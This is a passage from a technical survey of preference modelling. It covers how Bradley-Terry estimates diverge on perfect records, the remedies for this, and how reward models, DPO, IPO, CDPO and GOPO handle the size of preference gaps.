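The probability that the same option is chosen every time is 8 per cent for a gap of 2, 70 per cent for 4, 95 per cent for 6 and 99.9 per cent for 10. The standard way of fitting the model, maximum likelihood, selects the gap that makes the observed choices most probable. Here a larger gap always makes those choices slightly more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

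The run sets a lower limit on the gap, but no run, however long, sets an upper limit. If the gap were 1.8, the run would have a probability of 5 per cent, so the observer can reject smaller gaps, but not larger ones, at the one-sided 95 per cent level. A longer run raises the lower limit slowly, to 3.5 after 100 mornings and 5.8 after 1,000.

A nearly perfect record gives a finite estimate, but an imprecise one. The standard error of the log-odds, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is approximately

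1 / √(n p (1 − p)),

where n is the number of choices. With observed frequencies, this equals √(1/wins + 1/losses), so the rarer outcome largely determines the precision.

| Times she takes tea, out of 20 | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 1.03 |
| 20 | Infinite | Undefined |

To measure the log-odds as precisely at a choice probability of 99 per cent as at 50 per cent, the observer needs 25 times as many choices. At 99.9 per cent, the observer needs 250 times as many.

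### The tails of the link function

Even an exact frequency would not settle the size of the gap. Suppose she takes tea over milk 99.9 per cent of the time and tea over coffee 75 per cent. The ratio of the two gaps depends on how quickly the link function flattens out near certainty:

| Link function | Gap at 99.9% divided by gap at 75% |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0 |
| Normal (probit) | 4.6 |
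| Logistic (logit) | 6.3 |
| Cauchy, a bell curve with very heavy tails | 318 |

The logit and probit curves are almost indistinguishable over the range where most choices fall, so a good fit there is little help in choosing between them at the ends. Both reach 100 per cent only at an infinite gap, but a straight line reaches it at twice the gap that gives 75 per cent. On the straight line, a drinker who always took tea over milk would therefore have a gap at least twice the one that gives 75 per cent.

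Occasional slips also limit how strong a preference can appear. If she picks up one of the two cups without looking on one morning in a hundred, she cannot take tea more than 99.5 per cent of the time, however much she prefers it. In the long run, an observer who ignored these slips would never find log-odds above 5.3.

### When the estimates are finite

With more than two options, the estimated gap between two of them can be finite even if one has won every comparison with the other. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1929, and Lester Ford in 1957, that finite Bradley-Terry estimates exist exactly when, however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a diagram with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten. The estimates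 exist exactly when we can follow arrows from any option to any other.

Suppose someone chooses 20 times between each pair of three drinks. She takes tea over coffee 15 times and coffee over milk every time. If she also takes tea over milk every time, milk is never chosen, so no arrow leaves it and its utility has no finite estimate. If she takes milk over tea just once, arrows lead from milk to tea and from tea to coffee, so all the estimates are finite. Tea then leads coffee by 0.9, and coffee leads milk by 3.3, although she never took milk over coffee. The 3.3 depends heavily on the single choice of milk, and a second choice of milk over tea would reduce it to 2.6.

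Comparing every option with at least one other is therefore not enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. An observer can check Ford's condition only after seeing the choices, but can make it likely to hold by repeating comparisons and avoiding very unequal options. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that both options win at least once in every pair, which is more than Ford's condition requires. With three drinks and 50 choices per pair, that chance is at least 99 per cent if she takes the best over the worst 88 per cent of the time. If she takes it 99 per cent of the time, about 640 choices per pair are needed for the same guarantee.

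Models with extra features need extra conditions for their estimates to be finite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) covers models with an advantage for one position, such as playing at home. If the observer always offers tea first and she always takes it, the estimated advantage of coming first can also become infinite.

### Putting a finite number on a perfect record

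The simplest remedy is to drop pairs in which one option is always chosen, but this discards the evidence of the strongest preferences. It also biases the estimates for the remaining pairs. If someone chooses tea over milk 95 per cent of the time, she will choose tea every time in about 36 per cent of runs of 20 choices. An observer who discards those runs will find an average frequency of 92 per cent in the others.

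Adding half a win to each side keeps the pair in the analysis. Twenty wins and no losses become 20.5 and 0.5, a gap of 3.7 in log-odds. However, a perfect record over 10 choices gives 3.0 and one over 200 gives 6.0, so the estimate mostly reflects the number of choices observed. David Firth's 1993 correction adds a penalty to reduce bias in the estimates. For a single pair, this is the same as adding half a win to each side, but with more options the penalty depends on the full set of comparisons.

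A prior is the observer's view of how plausible each gap is before seeing any choices. With a normal prior centred on zero, the most probable gap after 20 wins in 20 is 2.1 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 3.8 if it is 3, and 5.8 if it is 10. The observer has to decide in advance how strong preferences usually are, and after a perfect record the estimated gap depends largely on that decision. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, recommend priors when comparisons are few, because the ordinary estimates become unstable. They describe earlier work that set four requirements for a prior, including that it should not matter which outcome we label a win, or whether we leave an option out. Independent normal priors meet all four requirements, but the Jeffreys prior, which corresponds to Firth's penalty,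 does not.

Some analysts prefer not to assign a number when an estimate doesn't exist. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses the diagram of wins to analyse experiments where this happens. In the example where milk never wins, tea still leads coffee by a finite amount, and the observer can report that milk is worse than both by an unknown margin.

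The remaining remedy is to collect different data. The observer can look for drinks that rank between tea and milk, so that the person choosing takes each drink over the next about 75 per cent of the time. Four such steps give a total logit gap of 4.4. If the observer instead used the 80 choices for these steps to compare tea and milk directly, there would be a 37 per cent chance that milk never won. Linking options uses no invented wins and no prior, but it assumes that gaps add up and that the noise is the same at every step. Similar options are easier to compare, so a chain of close variants can exaggerate the total. A chain of vouchers that rise in value by ten cents gives no finite answer, because the person takes the larger voucher at every step.

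| Remedy | Logit gap after 20 wins in 20 | Assumption about strength |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | The strongest preferences can be left out |
| Half a win each, or Firth's correction | 3.7 | A perfect record hides a gap that depends on its length |
| Normal prior | 2.1 to 5.8 in the examples above | Typical strengths are known in advance |
| Intermediate options | Depends on the steps | Small gaps add up, with equal noise |

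### When every pair has one label

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, note that the data used to train reward models typically contain a single comparison for each prompt. The observed choice frequency for each pair is therefore always 0 or 1. At the one-sided 95 per cent level, a single win is compatible with any gap above −2.9, so even the direction of the preference is uncertain.

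Training nevertheless increases the gap for as long as it can. The usual loss for a labelled pair, which training tries to minimise, is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−gap))),

where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and never reaches zero.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which a single label can mislead a language model. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The estimated gap between the first two will be close to the truth. The first answer beats the third 73 per cent of the time, but whichever wins their single comparison, the fitted gap between them is infinite. If the third wins, as it does 27 per cent of the time, a language model trained to maximise the fitted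 reward will settle on it.

In this example, each answer has its own freely adjustable score. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so a change that widens one gap also alters others. Suppose a simple model scores answers only by length, and annotators label 100 different pairs in which one answer is 50 words longer. If they prefer the longer answer in 73 pairs, the best-fitting gap for 50 extra words is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. The gap is finite even though each pair was labelled only once.

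Shared parameters thus let choices on different pairs substitute for repeated choices on the same pair. This is reasonable if length is the only thing that affects the annotators' choices. But the annotators might always prefer the longer answer in 73 of the pairs and the shorter answer in the other 27. The fitted gap would still be 1.0, although no pair had a choice probability of 73 per cent. Shared parameters also fail to keep the fitted gaps finite if the model has enough of them to rank every training pair correctly, because multiplying all its scores by a larger number then always improves the fit.

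Developers use other means to keep the gaps finite:

- Regularisation penalises large scores or parameters, much as a normal prior does.
- Early stopping ends training before the gaps grow too large. If each step changes a single pair's gap by the slope of the loss, the gap reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reward model's performance on new comparisons can worsen after one pass through the data.
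- Label smoothing replaces each label of 1 with a slightly lower number. A label of 0.95 has a best-fitting gap of 2.9, and 0.99 has one of 4.6. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends this for strong preferences, on which reward models tend to overfit.

For a pair with a single label, each of these methods replaces an infinite gap with a finite one that depends on the developer's settings. Zhu and colleagues try to make the correction depend more on the data by gradually replacing each label with the model's own prediction. Predictions for pairs with many comparisons then approach the true frequencies, while rarely compared pairs have little influence.

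### Infinite gaps in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit gap between answers A and B is

β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is meant to control how closely the model stays to its starting point.

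In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) gave an early analysis of what happens when one answer always wins. If A is always chosen over B, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap between them. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability, however strongly the penalty β holds it to the reference policy. This can happen even if the true probability of choosing A is 0.8, since three labels will all favour A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggested that ordinary reward models were more robust because, in practice, training left them underfitted.

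Their alternative, IPO, gives the bracketed difference in the formula above a finite target of 1/(2β) for each labelled pair. If two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, the winner ends up with a probability of 62 per cent when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 0.1, whereas DPO takes it to 100 per cent in both cases. IPO restores control over training but does not measure strength of preference, because a slightly better answer and a far better one have the same target if each has won its only comparison.

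Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved that if every answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, all the best solutions for DPO have infinite gaps. A larger β can slow the growth of the gaps but cannot keep them finite. These solutions need only give every losing answer zero probability and every winning answer some probability, however small, so the model may put nearly all its probability on answers that nobody has compared. Fisch and colleagues propose training a reward model first and making DPO's implicit gaps match the reward model's finite ones. This worked better than DPO or IPO on a summarisation task where the labels were misleadingly associated with length.

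*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds the same difficulty in mathematics, where a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. The two often share many steps, so driving the incorrect solution's probability to zero can also damage the model's ability to produce correct ones. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) responds to the problem by using a reward model to adjust training for each pair, since one value of β does not suit both easy and difficult comparisons. Like Fisch and colleagues' remedy, this relies on the reward model having sensible gaps between its scores.

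Sharing parameters can also make DPO's result depend on which comparisons the developer collected. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model with one adjustable parameter. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but DPO favours the second-best answer for some choices of how many times each pair is compared.

Two proposals from 2026 address the uncertainty more directly. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them cautiously, favouring answers on which the models agree. A single misleading label can then directly affect only one model. Their guarantee covers the simplified case in which each answer has its own entry in a table.

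Hong and colleagues train a reward model with a prior on each choice probability, and prove that the loss for each pair then has a unique finite optimum. As with the tea drinker's perfect record, the prior's weight determines the size of the reward gap. With a uniform prior and one example comparison in the prompt, the optimal probability for a pair's winner is 2/3 when the prior has full weight, a gap of 0.7. With half weight the probability is 3/4, the same as adding half a win to each side. With a tenth of the weight it is 11/12, a gap of 2.4.

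Finite gaps can still be very large. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on four public datasets. The average learned gap ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Read as log-odds, gaps of that size would mean the higher-scored option is chosen more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the models ranked only 74 to 82 per cent of test pairs correctly, as judged by a stronger reward model. The paper's guarantee that training recovers the true gaps assumes that scores are limited in size.

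### Near-certain preferences and small errors

Large gaps also make a model's other predictions fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider two options that both beat a third almost every time. Suppose A beats C 99 per cent of the time and B beats C 98 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and B is the difference between two large log-odds, 4.6 and 3.9, so A should beat B 67 per cent of the time. If training puts A's frequency against C at 98.01 per cent instead of 99, the prediction falls to 50 per cent. If it puts the frequency at 99.99, the prediction rises to 99.5. (The paper prints 96 per cent for the last case, but its own formula gives 99.5.)

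Collecting more data helps only slowly. Even after 1,000 comparisons of A with C and 1,000 of B with C, the 95 per cent interval for how often A beats B would run from 48 to 81 per cent. About 30 direct comparisons of A with B would be as informative. Intermediate options are therefore useful only if they are close enough to their neighbours to both beat them and lose to them reasonably often.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the same fragility appears in a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the second beat the third. The data included no comparisons between the first and the third. The researchers then asked each trained model about that pair 200 times. Relatively small changes in the data could switch the answers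 from almost always one animal to almost always the other. Some of these jumps occurred where the formula did not predict them, and the researchers attribute this to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training.

They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or deliberately weaken near-certain preferences. Weakening them makes predictions for new pairs more stable, but makes the fitted gap smaller than the labels imply. They suggest accepting the fragility may be reasonable for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. They also show that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect.

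## What do the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons measure?

A reward model gives answer A to prompt x a score, r(x,A). The usual training loss, −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−gap))), depends only on the gap r(x,A) − r(x,B) between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the data do not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 3 and 1, and two pieces of code scores of 12 and 11. Adding 100 to both poems' scores wouldn't change its prediction about which poem people prefer. We therefore can't conclude that the code is better than the poems, and a developer can't use a fixed score, such as 5, as the cut-off for acceptable answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the lack of a trustworthy cut-off as a main weakness of these models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds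 that comparisons between domains have no basis if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects on later training, and advises against treating its raw scores as absolute utilities.

Differences in score between responses to the same prompt have a clearer meaning. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their rewards, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) sets out. But the loss measures that difference in units of noise, and the noise scale σ is set to 1 for every prompt. If annotators judge medical answers with three times as much noise as poems, an improvement to a medical answer gets a third of the reward gap that an equally valuable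 improvement to a poem gets.

### When does a score fit the data?

Pukdee and colleagues start from the dataset instead of assuming that a true score exists. Each entry records a prompt, a winner and a loser. For any two answers A and B, the choice probability is the share of their comparisons that A wins. A Bradley-Terry score fits these probabilities if and only if they follow Luce's rule, under which the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their v values. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. No score fits all three pairs if A beats C only 75 per cent of the time, or if C usually beats A, which makes a cycle.

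Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a score. For each prompt, the developer draws the winner from one source and the loser from another, independently. The score is then

r(x,A) = ln(p₊(A) / p₋(A)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources produce A. Suppose a developer uses a strong language model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. If the strong model gives answer A 30 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, A's score is ln 3, or 1.1. An answer B that both give 10 per cent of the time has a score of 0. A wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with B, as the gap of 1.1 predicts.

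The gap in this example measures how differently the two models write. It can't measure how much anyone prefers A, because nobody compared the answers. An answer that the strong model gives ten times as often as the weak one scores 2.3, whether the difference comes from a correct dosage or a phrase the strong model often uses. Pukdee and colleagues prove, conversely, that whenever a score fits a set of choice probabilities, two independent sources could have produced them. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the score came from someone's preferences. They also warn that a score may fit badly when people create each winner by editing the loser, because the two answers are then not independent.

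Pukdee and colleagues show that when no score fits the choice probabilities exactly, training finds the score that minimises the average divergence between the actual and predicted probabilities. Pairs that appear more often get more weight, so the result depends on which pairs the developer collected. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.0 for every pair, but no score can make all three gaps 1.0, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best-fitting gaps are as follows.

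| Comparisons of A with C, for each comparison in the other pairs | Gap, A over B | Gap, A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The annotators behave identically in all three rows, yet the gap between A and B almost doubles from the last row to the first.

More data will not remove this kind of error. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model and on choices that departed from it but were best approximated by the same Bradley-Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to those scores in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

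### Where the size of a gap matters

Developers use reward models to train language models. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point:

average score − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the model's answers, where π is the probability it now gives an answer and π₀ the probability it gave at the start. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from answer B to answer A must bring no net gain. The shift gains r(A) − r(B) in score and costs β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))] in penalty. Setting the two equal gives

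π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β),

so the best policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). This is the relation that DPO uses to define its implicit gap.

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt has no effect, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, and since the developer tunes β anyway, a common scale does no harm. But one β can't correct a scale that differs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a matching result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Two reward functions rank all possible language models in the same order by average score exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other, with the same multiple for every prompt, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

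Suppose some prompts have two answers that differ only in style, and annotators choose the better-written one 95 per cent of the time. Other prompts have two answers that differ only in safety. The danger is hard to spot, so annotators choose the safer one 70 per cent of the time. The gaps are 2.9 for style and 0.85 for safety. If the language model starts out giving each answer half the time, the best policy depends on β like this:

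| β | Gives the better-written answer | Gives the safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 84% |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

When β is 1, the trained model gives each answer as often as the annotators chose it. It gives the unsafe answer 30 per cent of the time because annotators missed the danger that often.

If the safer answer is really worth five times as much as the better style, the noise in safety judgments must be about 17 times the noise in style judgments. With the style gap still at 2.9, the safety gap should then be 14.7, and the model would give the safer answer almost every time even with β at 1. The developer could instead lower β to 0.18, which would make the model give the safer answer 99 per cent of the time. But this exaggerates every other gap too, so a stylistic quirk that annotators favoured only 60 per cent of the time would appear in 90 per cent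 of answers.

The distortion can also reverse the order of two answers. If a reward model learns these two gaps and adds them up when scoring a well-written dangerous answer and a clumsy safe one, the dangerous answer scores 2.1 higher. With β at 1, the model gives it 89 per cent of the time. Asking annotators to compare such answers directly could correct the mistake, if they notice the danger.

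### Typos and medical errors

Whitfill and Slocum argue that choices between answers to the same prompt are the wrong kind of data for such trade-offs. In one of their examples, model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B makes small improvements on two others. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, model A is far better.

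They turn this into an impossibility theorem. No training method that sees only which answer is better for each prompt can always select the most preferred model from those available. The proof needs just two models:

1. The first model is better on one prompt, and the second is better on another.
2. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another developer cares more about the second. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt.
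3. Both developers therefore produce identical labels, so any method selects the same model for both.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

The theorem applies only when the developer has to trade off the quality of answers to different prompts. If some available model gives the best answer to every prompt, the labels are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum have some evidence that trade-offs occur in practice. They tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, and 27 per cent had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell.

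Another limit is that the labels in the theorem contain no noise. Each one records the true direction of preference, so repeating a comparison would add no information. If choices followed the Bradley-Terry model with equal noise, their frequencies would also contain information about the strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequencies can't always distinguish a minor improvement from a major one. In one of their examples, two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100 per cent of the time in both cases, so the model would treat the improvements as equally important.

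This is the problem of the two vouchers again, and it is a strong objection to treating frequency as importance. It doesn't show that only numerical ratings can solve the problem, because a developer could use another simple choice and ask people which of the two improvements they would rather have. One such question would be enough in the two-model proof. With thousands of prompts, the developer would need a great many, whereas rating each improvement on a common scale would let the developer compare any two.

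### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as the common scale. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, an annotator ranked the answers and stated the most she would pay to get the better one instead of the worse, though no one actually paid. The annotators reported that doing both took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only ranking the answers.

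Two examples suggest that the amounts are informative. In one, the two answers to a question about common data structures were a list with explanations and a spreadsheet error, "#NAME?", and the annotator valued the difference at 6.34. In the other, two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family" differed by only 0.13. However, on a small set that several annotators labelled, Whitfill and Slocum found only about 67 per cent agreement among them. Some of the amounts are also not sums of money, because the researchers tried other scales, such as counting a reference improvement as 1, and included those answers too.

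To test whether ordinary labels already capture strength of preference, they trained one model with DPO on the choices and another on the stated amounts. They compared each model's implicit reward gaps with amounts it had not seen. The model trained on amounts had a 56 per cent lower squared error.

That figure probably overstates how much information the amounts add. Training on amounts pulls a model's uncertain predictions towards the average, while training on choices spreads the gaps out. Suppose the gaps and the amounts both average zero, have the same spread and have a correlation of ρ. Shrinking the gaps by the best factor then reduces the squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2, which is 35 per cent if ρ is 0.3, without any new information about preferences. Shrinking can't remove more than half the error here unless the correlation is negative, so the amounts probably did add something.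 Comparing correlations would have been more informative.

Using money to measure value also requires that each extra dollar be worth the same to an annotator however much she has already spent, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. This is reasonable for a few cents, but less so for large amounts. Suppose she has $100 to spend and the value she places on money is proportional to the logarithm of the amount she has. If she would pay $9.50 for one improvement, she would pay about $63 for another that is worth ten times as much to her, so the amounts would make the second look only 6.6 times as valuable.

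A dollar may also matter more to one annotator than to another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes such differences but also assumes that every annotator's preferences are equally strong overall. Annotators are also not the people at risk, so they may state a modest amount for avoiding a medical error that would harm somebody else, whereas Whitfill and Slocum want to recover the developer's preferences. They cite studies in which real and hypothetical payments were broadly similar, but people in those studies were mostly valuing things for themselves.

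### Must the values follow a logistic curve?

Whitfill and Slocum also claim that the Bradley-Terry model requires people's values to have a logistic distribution. They take the stated amounts as evidence that the model is wrong, because the amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve.

The Bradley-Terry model does not require the gaps in value between different pairs of answers to follow a logistic curve or any other particular distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model from annotators who each perceive an answer's fixed value plus a personal bias. The logistic curve describes the difference between the biases for the two answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* obtains the same model by letting each answer's score vary along a double exponential curve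 of fixed shape. Under either derivation, every pair in a dataset could have a gap of exactly 1, and the better answer could still win 73 per cent of the time, as the model predicts.

The amounts may not be evidence against the model, because stating an amount is a different task from choosing. People may round their answers, or avoid extreme amounts because they have a fixed budget to spread over all the prompts. The amounts would be evidence against the model if each one were the true gap plus the same disturbance that affects a choice, since adding an independent logistic disturbance to the gaps can't produce tails thinner than the logistic curve's. A better test would have the same annotator choose between the same two answers many times, and compare how often she picks each one with the amount she states.

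### Does training on amounts produce better models?

Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO so that the target for each pair's implicit gap is the stated amount. They call their version cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). IPO, described in the previous section, also gives each gap a finite target, but the target is the same for every pair.

Their most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to ask annotators which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time and DPO 83 per cent. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was correct 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent. This is good evidence that the amounts help to resolve trade-offs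 between prompts, whatever their flaws as a measure of value.

Another experiment used an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. CDPO was trained on the exact gaps between scores, while DPO was trained only on which score was higher. CDPO achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. The experiment shows how useful accurate gaps would be, but it doesn't test whether people can supply them.

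The last experiment used the human amounts to train a full language model, Mistral-7B. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each difference between answers was and judged whether it mainly concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
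| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was barely more accurate than DPO overall, but it was more accurate on substance and less accurate on style, as Whitfill and Slocum had hoped. The improvements are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Arena-Hard wins rose by more than half, though from a very low base. The results also varied greatly with β. When β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked the preferred answer higher 65 per cent of the time and DPO 50 per cent. When β was 0.25, both did so only 34 per cent of the time.

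### When order is enough

For some purposes the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. People often use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of, say, sixteen answers to a prompt. Any scores that put the answers in the right order will select the same one. Sun and colleagues call getting the order right "order consistency" and argue that it is enough for optimisation. If so, a reward model may stretch or squeeze the true rewards in any way that keeps their order.

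They use this argument to propose a simpler kind of reward model. It treats each answer separately, learns to predict whether the answer won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as a score. In more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, they found this an effective alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss. They also see no reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. The usual data don't connect the scores for poems with the scores for code, but comparisons across prompts would.

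When a model gives different answers on different occasions, judging it requires the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a risky action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and a safe one that is always mediocre. Suppose one language model gives an excellent answer 90 per cent of the time and a harmful one 10 per cent, while another always gives a mediocre answer. If the excellent, mediocre and harmful answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first model averages 1.8 and is better than the second. If the harmful answer instead has a reward of −20, the order of the answers is unchanged, but the first model averages −0.2 and is worse. The sizes of the gaps also matter when training penalises a model for moving away from the starting model, because exp(r/β) depends on the size of every gap.

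Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that deliberately removes some of this information. GRPO scores several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are good and half are bad, the good ones get +1 and the bad ones −1, whether the original gap between their scores was 2.9 or 0.85. This corrects the imbalance between style and safety in the earlier example if the two improvements are equally valuable, but if safety is worth five times as much, GRPO discards that difference too.

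In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) go further and use only the ranking of answers within each group. The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. They argue that reward models rank answers well, but that the sizes of the gaps between scores are noisy and poorly calibrated. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on tasks such as summarisation and chat. Models trained on rankings alone reached higher rewards than those trained with GRPO, and language-model judges preferred the ranking-trained models' answers at most stages of training. In one comparison, a model trained on rankings reached GRPO's final reward on new prompts by step 100, before GRPO had finished.

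Part of this advantage may come from larger training steps. With eight answers in a group, the values from −2 to 2 have an average square of 1.7, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the model away from its starting point faster. Still, if the score gaps had contained much reliable information about strength, discarding them should have done more harm.

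Choi and colleagues' results are compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's. Choi and colleagues discard gaps that a reward model inferred from choices, whereas Whitfill and Slocum add amounts that people stated. It may be right to distrust the inferred gaps and still collect the stated amounts.

### How a reward model can learn some strength

Kaufmann and colleagues give reasons to think that ordinary reward models learn more than the order of answers. The loss is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities are correct, so training favours larger gaps between scores where annotators choose more consistently. A network also has to give similar answers similar scores, so it can learn how consistent annotators are by combining many different pairs, even if each pair has only one label, as in the earlier example of answers that differed in length.

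They tested this on simulated choices with known utilities. They measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and fitted utility gaps, ignoring which option each gap favoured. A model that had learned only the order would score zero. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored well above zero in every setting, so it had learned something about strength. But the simulation assumed that choosers become more consistent as the utility gap grows, and the typo and the medical error call that assumption into question. Where noise varies with the subject, a network will learn how consistent the choices are just as readily, but its gaps will be wrong as measures of value.

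Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the gaps between a neural network's scores approach the true gaps in reward if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features the network sees. The guarantee is weakest for near-certain choices.

Adding human ratings of strength has had modest effects. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) weights the loss for each pair by how strongly annotators said they preferred the winner. Its reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for one trained with the ordinary loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the weighted loss again. Weighting makes errors on strong preferences count more in training, but it doesn't set a target for the gap between the two scores. If a pair's scores could be set independently of every other pair, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, whatever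 the weight.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. When they used annotators' labels of each preference as slight or clear, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they instead used the level of agreement among four annotators, it rose by 3.0 points. Agreement may be a cleaner signal, but it measures how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly each person prefers it. RewardBench 2 also tests only whether a model ranks the right answer first, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the score gaps are the right size.

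### Do score gaps match human ratings of strength?

A large average gap does not reliably indicate a good measurement. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models on public datasets. The one trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data had a larger average gap than the one trained on the SHP dataset (10.8 against 8.8), but ranked fewer test pairs correctly (74 per cent against 78). This is probably because the HH-RLHF comparisons concentrate on safety, while the test covered general instructions.

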